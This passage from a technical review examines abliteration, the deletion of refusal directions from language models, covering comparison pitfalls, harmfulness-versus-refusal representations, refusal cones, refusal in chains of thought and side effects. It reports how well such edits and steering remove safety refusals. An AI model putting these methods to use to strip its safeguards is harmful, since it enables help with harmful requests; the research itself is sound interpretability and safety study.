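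The methods that Young compared under the name abliteration vary even more. Some remove one to six directions, and another makes rank-50 changes to the weights without using a refusal direction.

"One direction removed" is therefore accurate for the 2024 edit but often not for a downloadable model. It gives the wrong number of vectors for the Gemma3-27B edit, and "removed" is too strong for the publisher's edit of Gemma 4 12B. If a model has also been healed, the phrase omits that step. An accurate description would include the number of vectors, the prompts they came from, where and how strongly the edit acts, and any later changes to the model. Many publishers don't provide this information. 10a Labs found no sign of the technique in the metadata of 21% of originals, and for another 17% could tell only that it was some form of abliteration.

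### Two false leads in one comparison

Even a perfect description of the edit would not cover every difference between two downloads. Fafuła found this while testing whether abliteration changes judgement under uncertainty, by comparing original and edited models' weekly forecasts of whether Polish shares would rise or fall.

In a pilot, the edited model expressed less uncertainty than the original and gave no low-confidence answers. These differences may have come from compression rather than the edit, because different software had compressed each model to a 4-bit number format. A 4-bit format has only 16 codes for a weight, so the software has to round, and two programs may round differently.

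In a model with 4,096 dimensions, deleting a direction no more prominent than a random one changes a weight matrix by roughly 1.6% of its overall size. Rounding the weights to 16 levels typically changes the matrix by several times that. Rounding errors are scattered, while the deletion always acts along the same direction, so size alone doesn't determine which affects behaviour more. But if the two models were rounded differently, their outputs could differ even without any edit.

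Fafuła started again with the 16-bit weights that the publishers had released. The edited Gemma model now stated slightly lower confidence than the original, the opposite of the pilot's result, but it still used fewer words of doubt. With five attempts at each forecast, the pilot's answers had disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% for the four models in the new runs.

The pilot can't show how much of this came from the compression. Someone had also inserted a component that routes tokens within the model and modified the chat template, and Fafuła attributes the instability partly to a complicated prompt. It is safer to conclude that the pilot pair was unsuitable for the comparison than that mismatched rounding caused the false result.

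The second problem turned up in the new runs. The edited Gemma came with an older version of the file that applies the chat template. This version put the standing instructions inside list brackets and replaced their line breaks with visible codes, while the original model received them as clean text. Fafuła discarded the run and collected all 5,400 of the edited model's forecasts again, using the original's template and the same edited weights.

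The main difference between the two models was larger after this correction, so faulty packaging can evidently hide part of an effect as well as create a false one.

The edited Qwen model also came with a different template, but for these prompts that template produced the same text as the original, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 cases. Comparing files was not enough to tell this harmless difference from the harmful one, which Fafuła could do only by checking the text each model received.

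Fafuła concludes that such artefacts are "the rule, not the exception" in studies of community-modified models. Two cases in one research project are too few to establish that, but they cast doubt on any comparison that doesn't report these checks, especially when most downloadable copies are compressed.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference in behaviour to the edit, researchers need two models that differ only by the edit. In practice, they have to match several things:

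- **The starting model.** Developers release several versions under similar names, so the comparison should use the exact version that the editor started from.
- **The number format.** Both models should have the same precision, and if they are compressed, the same software should have done it in the same way.
- **The input.** The two models should receive identical tokens, which requires checking the text after the template has processed it.
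- **The way the models run.** The software and the rules for choosing each token should be the same, with enough repeated answers to separate an effect from chance.
- **Later training.** If someone healed the edited model, the comparison measures the deletion and the healing together.

Researchers should also check that the edited model has lost its refusals. Fafuła did this with six sensitive prompts. The original models refused all or nearly all of them, and the edited models refused at most one in six.

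Fafuła's final design does well on most of this list but is weaker on the edit itself. Fafuła took both edited models from the same publisher to hold the method fixed, and when one effect went in opposite directions in Gemma and Qwen, attributed the difference to the original models. But the publisher's procedure is not fully public, and the publisher may have edited different layers in the two models or used different strengths or prompts. Comparing each edited copy with its original is still informative about that copy, but the explanation for why the two comparisons disagree is much less secure.

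To link an effect to refusal in particular, researchers also need to compare it with the effect of a same-sized edit along a random direction, a control that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* included. If a published model's edit is unknown, researchers would first have to work out from the weights what the edit was so that they could match it.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by making the edit themselves, because they then know exactly what they changed and can prepare both copies the same way. But their results apply to their own edit, and the models people download may contain a different one.

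## What the refusal direction represents

Researchers who remove a refusal direction know exactly which vector they deleted, but they may not know what it represented. The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests reflects harmfulness, topic and tone. It also reflects the model's upcoming response, because by the end of the prompt the model is about to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones.

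### A subtraction with four ingredients

Suppose an activation had only four coordinates, which measure how harmful a prompt is, how closely it relates to a dangerous topic such as drugs, how blunt its tone is, and how strongly the model is about to refuse. Suppose the average activation is (0, 0, 0, 0) for harmless prompts and (2, 2, 1, 4) for harmful ones. The difference in means is then v = (2, 2, 1, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8).

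"Refusal direction" would be a reasonable name for r, since its cosine similarity with pure refusal is 0.8. But ablation takes the average harmful prompt to (0, 0, 0, 0), so the record of its harmfulness and topic disappears along with the refusal. The edit also affects harmless prompts. A nurse's question about the safe dose of a drug might have the activation (0, 2, 0, 0), with a projection of 0.8 on r. Ablation turns it into

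(0, 2, 0, 0) − 0.8 × (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8) = (−0.32, 1.68, −0.16, −0.64).

The model wasn't going to refuse this question, yet the edit weakened the topic coordinate by 16% and made the other three negative.

The example also shows why a successful ablation can't establish what the vector represents. If the model stops refusing after someone deletes r, it may have lost either the refusal coordinate or the harmfulness coordinate that a later layer uses to trigger refusal. Matching prompts by topic can remove some unwanted content from the subtraction. Harmfulness and refusal are harder to separate because safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

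### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to study three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template that follows it. They had noticed that all three models refused fewer harmful requests without the closing template tokens. Llama 3's refusal rate, for example, fell from 96% to 58.9%.

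At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests that the model handled wrongly. These were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which Llama 3 refused. At the last instruction token, the refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless average, and the answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful one. At the last template token, both results reversed. The activations seemed to reflect harmfulness at the first position and whether the model would refuse at the second.

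Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the instruction token and a refusal direction from the template token. They used much the same prompts for both, but in Llama 2 the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

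Both directions can cause refusal, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish their effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which can also express refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

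This is good evidence that a model's judgement of whether a request is harmful can differ from its decision to refuse, though the comparison was not quite even. The refusal direction had almost no effect when the researchers added it only to the instruction, so they added it to the whole input, including the template. They also had to reword the question for Llama 3.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, later got mixed results from adding a harm direction to two models. This flipped 33% of the judgements of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and, at first, 23% of those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with vectors of matched length and a random-direction control, the harm direction flipped none.

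Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their activations at the instruction token looked almost as harmful as before. Some jailbreaks similarly lowered the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high, though persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that models complied with harmful requests in some languages even though harmfulness was still readable from their activations. None of these cases is an ablation, but they make it plausible that an abliterated model still represents a request as harmful while answering it.

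Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from the template tokens, so on this evidence the vectors should contain more refusal than harmfulness, though how much more may depend on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that harmfulness and refusal were separable in five model families. They also computed both directions at every layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, using the same two token positions as Zhao and colleagues. The directions nearly coincided around layer 12 of 32 and were close to perpendicular at layer 27. Vectors that suppress refusal well often come from the middle of a network, so they may contain more harmfulness than the late-layer result suggests.

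Other measurements don't fully agree with these. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer between the harm direction and the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal. That change isn't a difference in means between two sets of prompts, which may explain the lack of overlap in the middle layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine between the refusal and harm directions of 0.98 at the instruction token but only 0.49 within the model's written reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson discounts the higher figure because the two vectors came from overlapping sets of prompts.

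There is also evidence against reading the vector as "about to refuse". *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) computed a refusal direction from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. Deleting it cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused lay among the answered prompts along this direction, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found such prompts on the refused side at the template token. The vector evidently controlled many refusals without marking refusal in general, so "refusal of harmful requests" would describe it better.

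### The direction before safety training

Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in their base models (the same models before chat training), using sets of 128 prompts. Harmful prompts already lay further along the direction than harmless ones, so safety training seems to have attached refusal to an existing representation. If that representation had other uses, such as helping the model predict how a text about a crime continues, ablation may disturb those too.

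*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, a vector from the chat model could both induce and suppress refusal in the base model. So the direction that Arditi and colleagues found in base models may partly be an early form of refusal, which makes it harder to argue that the older representation is something other than refusal.

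These base models may have learned to refuse from examples of chatbot answers. A comment on *Base LLMs refuse too* points out that neither was trained on unfiltered web text. The original LLaMA, trained before ChatGPT's answers could have entered its data, also refused some requests, but its directions transferred less well between the base and chat versions.

Two studies of the OLMo models, whose developer publishes checkpoints from different stages of training, suggest that safety training creates much of the refusal direction. For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction separately in the base and chat versions and found a cosine similarity of 0.155 between them. That is about twice the 0.070 that unrelated directions would rarely exceed, but far below the 1 of identical directions. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so the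 base model's direction was not moving towards the chat model's. By contrast, a set of directions for moral content had settled by the end of pretraining (a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the fully pretrained version) and still had a similarity of 0.757 with its earlier form after fine-tuning.

A cosine of 0.155 is compatible with what Arditi and colleagues saw in their four models. If the harmful and harmless averages in a base model are a distance D apart, they are still 0.155D apart along the chat model's direction. That can be enough to separate the two sets if activations otherwise vary little along that direction. A plot that shows separation in the base model is therefore consistent with either extensive or very little reuse of an old representation.

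Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 through its training. Deleting the difference in means had a negligible effect in the base model but suppressed refusal from supervised fine-tuning onwards. The base result is hard to interpret because that model rarely refused, which left little for the edit to remove.

In a second experiment by Labunets, a small training step towards the first word of a refusal moved activations in a middle layer along the refusal direction, on average. Steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. So in this model, the refusal direction contains at least some of what training on refusals adds.

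The edit probably removes more of an older representation in some models than in others. The evidence for reuse is stronger in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 than in OLMo-3. Even in the first two, the overlap alone does not show whether the chat model still uses that representation for anything besides refusal.

### Zero is not the harmless value

The four-coordinate example assumed that harmless prompts average zero. Real activations are often far from zero, and Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this matters for ablation. Setting the component along r to zero represents "no refusal" only if that component is normally near zero when the model isn't refusing. If harmless prompts have an average projection of 1, for example, ablation moves even a typical harmless prompt's projection to a value that may rarely occur otherwise.

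Their alternative deletes the component and then puts back its average value on harmless prompts. With μ for the average harmless activation, the edit becomes

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·μ).

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, which here is r(r·μ). In the earlier two-dimensional example, r was (0.6, 0.8), and ablation sent both x = (2, 1) and y = (1.4, 0.2) to (0.8, −0.6). Suppose y is the average harmless activation, μ, so its projection of 1 is the value of r·μ. The corrected edit adds back 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which sends x to (1.4, 0.2) and leaves y where it was. Ordinary ablation would have moved y even though there was no reason to refuse.

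Marshall and colleagues tested a version of the corrected edit on ten models, editing a single layer near the middle of each. Their version has an adjustable setting, where 0 gives the average for harmless prompts and 1 the average for harmful ones. The clearest difference from ordinary ablation came in an RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ordinary ablation reduced its output to strings of numbers and fragments, but with the corrected edit it complied fluently with a harmful request.

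That failure occurred in only one model, which had an unusual design. The transformers in the 2024 experiments kept writing fluently after ordinary ablation. By the affine argument, ablation should still shift their activations on harmless prompts, which could alter an answer without making it incoherent. The size of the shift depends on r·μ, which anyone with the weights can measure.

The harmless average is also an imperfect setting for "no refusal". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the edit controlled refusal almost completely only at settings of about −0.5 and 1.5, which lie beyond the two averages. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be flawed, or that the edit may leave some information about refusal in place.

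Weight orthogonalization leaves the component along r at zero, so models made this way lack the correction. A developer could give every token's embedding the same non-zero component along r, which would persist because no later block writes along r. But this constant would match the harmless average at every layer only if that average were the same throughout the network.

### Overlap with bias and moral judgement

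Lu and Rimsky (2024) found an early sign that refusal vectors overlap with others, in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*. They built vectors for gender, racial and religious bias from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, and compared each with a refusal vector. All the bias vectors had negative cosine similarity with refusal in the middle and late layers, though the similarity was weakest for gender. By the overlap formula given earlier, deleting a refusal direction that has a negative cosine with a bias vector raises a prompt's projection on that bias vector whenever its projection on refusal is positive.

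In Lu and Rimsky's experiments, adding a bias vector increased refusal, although its negative cosine with the refusal vector suggests it should have reduced it. When asked to complete "The woman worked as a", the steered model refused and called the sentence offensive. A later layer may have detected the biased content and triggered a refusal. Lu and Rimsky got more biased completions only when they also subtracted the refusal vector. Subtracting that vector alone produced bland answers, such as "doctor, lawyer, or engineer", and no additional bias. They used only a few sentences, and their refusal vector came from paired answers rather than from harmful and harmless prompts. Their result is a reason to check abliterated models for side effects on bias, but it is not evidence that such effects exist.

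Newer measurements show that the cosine between two directions is hard to interpret without a baseline. Near the end of the chat template, where researchers usually extract refusal directions, activations vary along few directions. Reblitz-Richardson estimates 8 to 15 effective directions in four models whose residual streams have thousands of dimensions, so even unrelated directions can have large cosines.

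Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with a direction that separated approving from disapproving moral judgements. The cosine similarity between them was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen2.5 and 0.08 in Llama 3.1. Unrelated directions would exceed 0.41, 0.42 and 0.51 respectively about one time in twenty, so none of the three models shows more overlap than chance could produce.

Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.604, even though by those numbers it should be the safest of the three models to edit. Deleting random directions left its accuracy at about 0.747. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction hardly changed accuracy (0.75 before, 0.73 after).

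Reblitz-Richardson suggests that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content and that the model commits to them early, so the ablation also affects the computation behind moral judgement. To test what refusal draws on, the study swapped activations between matched requests, either in full or only the moral part. Swapping the moral part alone reproduced 85% of the full swap's effect on refusal in Llama, but about 24% in OLMo-3. The explanation rests on a few dozen pairs of requests and two models that differ in many other ways. The evidence for the drop in Llama's accuracy is stronger, and the low cosine did not predict that drop.

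### Whether the label needs a meaning

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effects, so the name doesn't depend on what the direction represents. There may be no better name. If harm, certain topics and refusal nearly always occurred together in training, a model may have learned a single quantity that mixes them, and there would be no answer to which of the three it represents.

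The name "refusal direction" refers to one function that researchers tested for, but a vector can have several, so the name doesn't fully describe the edit's effects. By the same standard, the Llama 3.1 vector could also be called a moral-judgement direction, because deleting it lowers the model's accuracy on that task by about 15 percentage points, while deleting a random direction barely lowers it.

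## How many directions carry refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed in their 2024 paper that each model has at least one direction with the right effects. They acknowledge that they did not show it is the only one, although the paper's title refers to "a single direction". Their harmful prompts also did not test refusals that have little to do with safety, such as a model declining to transcribe a recording it cannot hear.

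A direction is sufficient if deleting it suppresses refusal. More than one direction can be sufficient, just as either disconnecting the battery or emptying the fuel tank stops a car from starting.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. The regions have the shape of a cone. Take N perpendicular vectors of length 1, called b₁ to b_N, and form every combination

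r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where no λ is negative and at least one is above 0. Two vectors give all the directions in a quarter of a plane, and three give all the directions that point into the room from one of its corners. The rule against negative values is there because subtracting one refusal direction from another could cancel their effects.

The search starts from random vectors and improves them by gradient descent. At each step it samples directions evenly from the cone and scores each one on how well it meets the "surgical ablation" requirement described earlier and on whether adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. It also scores the edges b₁ to b_N separately, because they tend to fail first. The search then adjusts the edges and makes them perpendicular again.

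Wollschläger and colleagues tested each finished cone by sampling 256 directions from it, deleting each in turn, and scoring the model's answers to the *JailbreakBench* requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. But the weakest sampled directions became less effective as the dimension grew, so a five-dimensional cone can contain directions whose deletion suppresses little refusal. Performance fell faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5-billion-weight model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-weight model, which may leave the larger model more room for separate directions.

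These results rule out a unique refusal direction, at least for the models tested. They don't show that refusal has several mechanisms, because a cone of directions can appear even if the model uses only one quantity to decide. Suppose a later layer adds two coordinates of the activation, and the model refuses if the total is above 3. A harmful request has the activation (2, 2), so the total is 4 and the model refuses.

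- Deleting (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), with a total of 2, and the model answers.
- Deleting (0, 1) leaves (2, 0), with the same result.
- Deleting (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.32, −0.24), with a total of 0.08.
- Deleting (0.8, −0.6), which lies outside the cone, leaves (1.68, 2.24), with a total of 3.92, and the model still refuses.

Every direction between the two perpendicular edges works, even though the layer uses only the total. The edges work least well, and would work even less well in higher dimensions. If five coordinates contributed equally to the total, deleting one would remove only a fifth of it, leaving it above the three-quarters threshold. Wollschläger and colleagues saw the same decline in their weakest samples, although real models are far more complicated than this sum.

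They have other evidence that different directions do different things. In the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, they sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each request. With few attempts, this worked better than sampling the same number of answers while deleting a single direction, but the advantage disappeared with many attempts. They also found refusal directions that barely affect each other when one is deleted, which is harder to explain with a single total.

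The training may have made the directions look more alike than they are. Wollschläger and colleagues deleted the ordinary difference-in-means direction to produce the target answers to harmful requests, so they trained every new direction to reproduce the effect of that deletion. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

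Cones show that many directions can suppress refusal of harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. They studied Gemma 2 (9 billion weights), Llama 3 (8 billion) and a Qwen chat model (7 billion).

Joad and colleagues used 11 sets of prompts from four public collections. Six sets concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Two contain requests beyond a model's abilities, or questions that treat it as a person, and two contain requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. The last comes from XSTest, which tests for unnecessary refusals. For each set, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

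In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and about a third of them were between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Unsupported tasks and indeterminate questions | 0.80 |
| General safety and help with crimes | 0.73 |
| General safety and unsupported tasks | 0.30 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
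| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests the model can't fulfil or make sense of. New samples of prompts from the same category gave directions with average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so small samples don't explain the differences. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain them either, since every category covered many subjects.

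The mid-range cosines are weaker evidence of overlap than they seem. Ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting an average over harmless prompts drawn from one shared pool. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and the harmless average were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions would start at the harmless average, 60 degrees apart, and have a cosine of 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore good evidence that two directions differ, but not that they share a refusal component.

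In Gemma, the direction for mistaken refusals, measured between harmless prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the main refusal direction. This fits *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, where the direction for refusing harmful requests was much the same across tasks but did not capture mistaken refusals.

### What happens when researchers add or delete these directions

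Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. The original model refused 50 of the harmful prompts and 50 of the harmless ones, and answered the rest.

Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma at high strength raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts. Most of the directions had a similar effect in Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised the rate to only 65–70% in Llama and had no clear effect in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over refusal.

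But when a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions are hard to see. At a lower strength, the directions had similar effects on Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, but its refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. These results are stronger evidence that the directions share a tendency towards refusal than that they are interchangeable.

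The directions also changed the reasons models gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues added the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's classified responses to harmful requests cited the model's own limitations. With the direction from incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the first direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

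Deleting a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Joad and colleagues deleted one safety direction from Gemma, then tested the model on 47 prompts of each kind that it had previously refused. The edited model refused none of the requests about crimes, hate speech or inappropriate topics. But it still refused 34% of incomplete requests and 45% each of indeterminate questions, unsupported tasks and questions that treated it as a person.

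They report a similar pattern in Llama and Qwen, but those tests reused prompts that Gemma had refused, and the unedited Llama and Qwen may have answered some of them. Some refusals counted as surviving the edit may therefore be new, and some apparent successes may be prompts that the model already answered. A separate test in Qwen used only prompts that Qwen itself had refused. In that test, a direction from a selected set of safety prompts removed 92% of safety refusals and 76% of refusals in the other cluster. The same method removed 96% and 25% in Gemma, so how much refusal survives depends heavily on the model.

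How much refusal a direction removes also depends on the prompts used to build it. In Gemma, two directions were built from the same safety collection, but with prompts chosen by different rules. One removed 76% of refusals in a mixed test, and the other removed 2%. A failed deletion therefore doesn't prove that there is a separate refusal mechanism, because the researcher may have chosen a poor direction.

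Joad and colleagues also report success rates of 81% in Gemma and 87% in Qwen for deleting a direction built from all 11 kinds of prompt. According to their detailed results, the Gemma figure comes from the best of five samples limited to short questions with clear refusals, and the Qwen figure comes from the selected safety prompts. Taking three prompts of each kind gave averages of 46% in Gemma and 35% in Qwen. A mixed direction can suppress several kinds of refusal, but the 81% and 87% figures overstate how reliably it does so.

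### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions had similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a trained network that breaks an activation into many features, each active on few inputs. For Gemma, they examined 16,384 features in each of three layers. They ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each kind of refusal.

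The lists overlapped heavily. In the middle of the three layers, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. Joad and colleagues describe a shared core plus a "tail" of features specific to certain kinds of refusal. Features in the core responded to requests for harmful or prohibited content, among other things. More specific features responded to requests for audio transcription, exact predictions or harassing messages.

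The size of the core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues count 893 features common to all 11 lists in that middle layer, but this can't be right if two of the lists share only 767. The other two layers have the same problem. Long lists may also exaggerate the overlap. Each feature is active on few inputs, so a list of 1,000 features may include many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

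An intervention gives better evidence that some of these features matter. Joad and colleagues took only the top ten features for each kind of refusal and added their average direction to the model. In Gemma, this raised refusals of harmful prompts to between 71% and 100%, while random features had much weaker effects.

The feature labels are less reliable. GPT-4 wrote them from the prompts that activated each feature most strongly, and its labels changed with the prompts. It labelled one feature as requests for publicly harmful messages in the combined data, but as requests for unsupported media in the data about model abilities. The feature may respond to something common to both kinds of request, or both labels may be wrong.

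### Refusal in a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their answer, so refusal can arise in more places. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four such models: a Llama and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning), Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the tokens in the chain of thought. The cosine similarity between the two was generally low in all four models. Some of that difference may come from comparing template tokens with ordinary words, so their deletion tests are more informative.

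They deleted each direction and scored answers to 24 requests that all four models had refused, with 0 for refusal and 1 for specific, convincing compliance. In the distilled Llama model, deleting the chain-of-thought direction gave an average of 0.89, compared with 0.29 for the end-of-prompt direction. In the other three models, deleting the end-of-prompt direction gave somewhat higher scores than deleting the chain-of-thought direction. In Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, deleting either one gave averages of only 0.50 to 0.60.

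The text of the chain of thought also affects refusal. For one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model refused in all 15 runs when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking for instructions. It nearly always complied when the reasoning began with an attempt to work out how someone might do it.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effects of activations and text in the same model. They used 100 harmful requests that it refused, and subtracted a refusal direction taken from the end of the instruction. This is steering rather than deletion. The compliance rates below are for the best layer where they varied the layer:

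| Chain of thought | Refusal direction subtracted | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written during steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written during steering | No | 48% |

Steering made the model comply with fewer than half of the requests when its original reasoning was kept. Letting the model rewrite its reasoning during steering raised compliance to 94%, and about half of that effect remained when Yang and colleagues kept the new reasoning but stopped steering. Part of the refusal was evidently in the reasoning text, which the model reads again as it writes its answer, so counting directions in the activations would miss that part.

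Steering along one direction still got past nearly all refusals when the model could rewrite its reasoning. The experiment is therefore evidence against refusal being only a direction, but it doesn't show that bypassing refusal takes more than one. It covers only one distilled model, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that refusal developed more gradually over the chain of thought in GPT-OSS-20B.

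### Incomplete and too broad at once

It is tempting to treat surviving refusals as a sign that an edit was gentle. But what an edit leaves behind is a separate matter from what else it changes. Suppose three coordinates measure refusal on safety grounds, refusal because the model lacks an ability, and something unrelated, such as how carefully the model checks its arithmetic. Take r = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and an activation x = (5, 5, 0). The projection is 4, so ablation gives

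x' = (5, 5, 0) − 4 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (1.8, 5, −2.4).

The edit removes only 64% of the safety refusal and none of the ability refusal. It also shifts the unrelated coordinate from 0 to −2.4.

Yamaguchi and colleagues saw both problems in real models. Deleting the chain-of-thought direction left much refusal in place in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The same kind of edit also lowered most of the four models' scores on harmless reasoning tests, typically by 5–30% of the original score. Using more directions might remove more of the remaining refusal, but each added direction could also remove something unrelated.

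### The case for a large shared component

The 2024 edit used a single vector, yet it worked on requests involving malware, fraud and harassment alike. That should not have happened if every kind of refusal had its own mechanism. The best explanation that fits the evidence for many directions is that they share a large component, and that deleting it is enough for most purposes.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* with 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in each group asks for something the model can't know, such as the phone number of a fictional person. Another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as a private person's number. The other two are answerable counterparts, one for each of these requests, which avoids the problem of a shared harmless average.

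Subtracting each counterpart from its refused prompt and averaging the results gave a knowledge-refusal direction and a safety-refusal direction. At the layer where the two agreed best, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models, which were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with and without extra refusal training. Choosing the best layer biases the figure upward, and keeping only prompts that all six models handled as intended may do so too, but the overlap is substantial.

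Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, halfway between the two, and a specific remainder. The common part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the remainder 0.32–0.39. Both lengths follow from the cosine between the two directions, so they are not further evidence. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the common part has length √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even for perpendicular vectors.

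The shared part seems to matter more for safety refusals. Son and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise safety refusals, and it also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. In the last layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. The researchers suggest that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

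This account explains why deleting one direction can suppress many kinds of safety refusal, why some refusals survive the deletion, and why adding different directions makes models refuse in different words. The causal sequence it proposes is less well established, because Son and colleagues did not delete the common direction. Adding the two refusal directions also had a much smaller effect in their specially trained Gemma model than in the Llama one.

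A large shared component also makes the edit more likely to remove refusals it wasn't meant to. People who make abliterated models want to remove safety refusals, but replies like "I don't know that person's number" may depend partly on the same component. An edited model that stops declining such questions may invent answers. Joad and colleagues' deletions removed from a quarter (in Gemma) to three-quarters (in Qwen) of refusals of impossible or unclear requests. The researchers recorded only whether the models still refused, so it is unknown how many of the new answers were made up.

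## How deleting one direction changes other computations

Deleting the refusal direction can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. Thousands of components read the same residual stream, each along its own direction, so the deletion alters the input of every component whose direction overlaps with the deleted one. The outputs of those components then change, which alters the input to later layers.

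### The first-order effect

When a component reads the residual stream along a unit vector v, ablation changes its input by −(r·x)(r·v), the overlap formula given earlier. Here r·x is how far the activation lies along r, and r·v is the overlap between r and v. The change is large only if both factors are large. With an overlap of 0.3, the input drops by 3 on a prompt where r·x = 10, but by only 0.3 on a prompt where r·x = 1.

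The effect of a drop of 3 depends on how much the component's input normally varies from prompt to prompt. If it varies by about 1, the edit pushes the input well outside its usual range, but if it varies by 50, the edit probably makes no difference.

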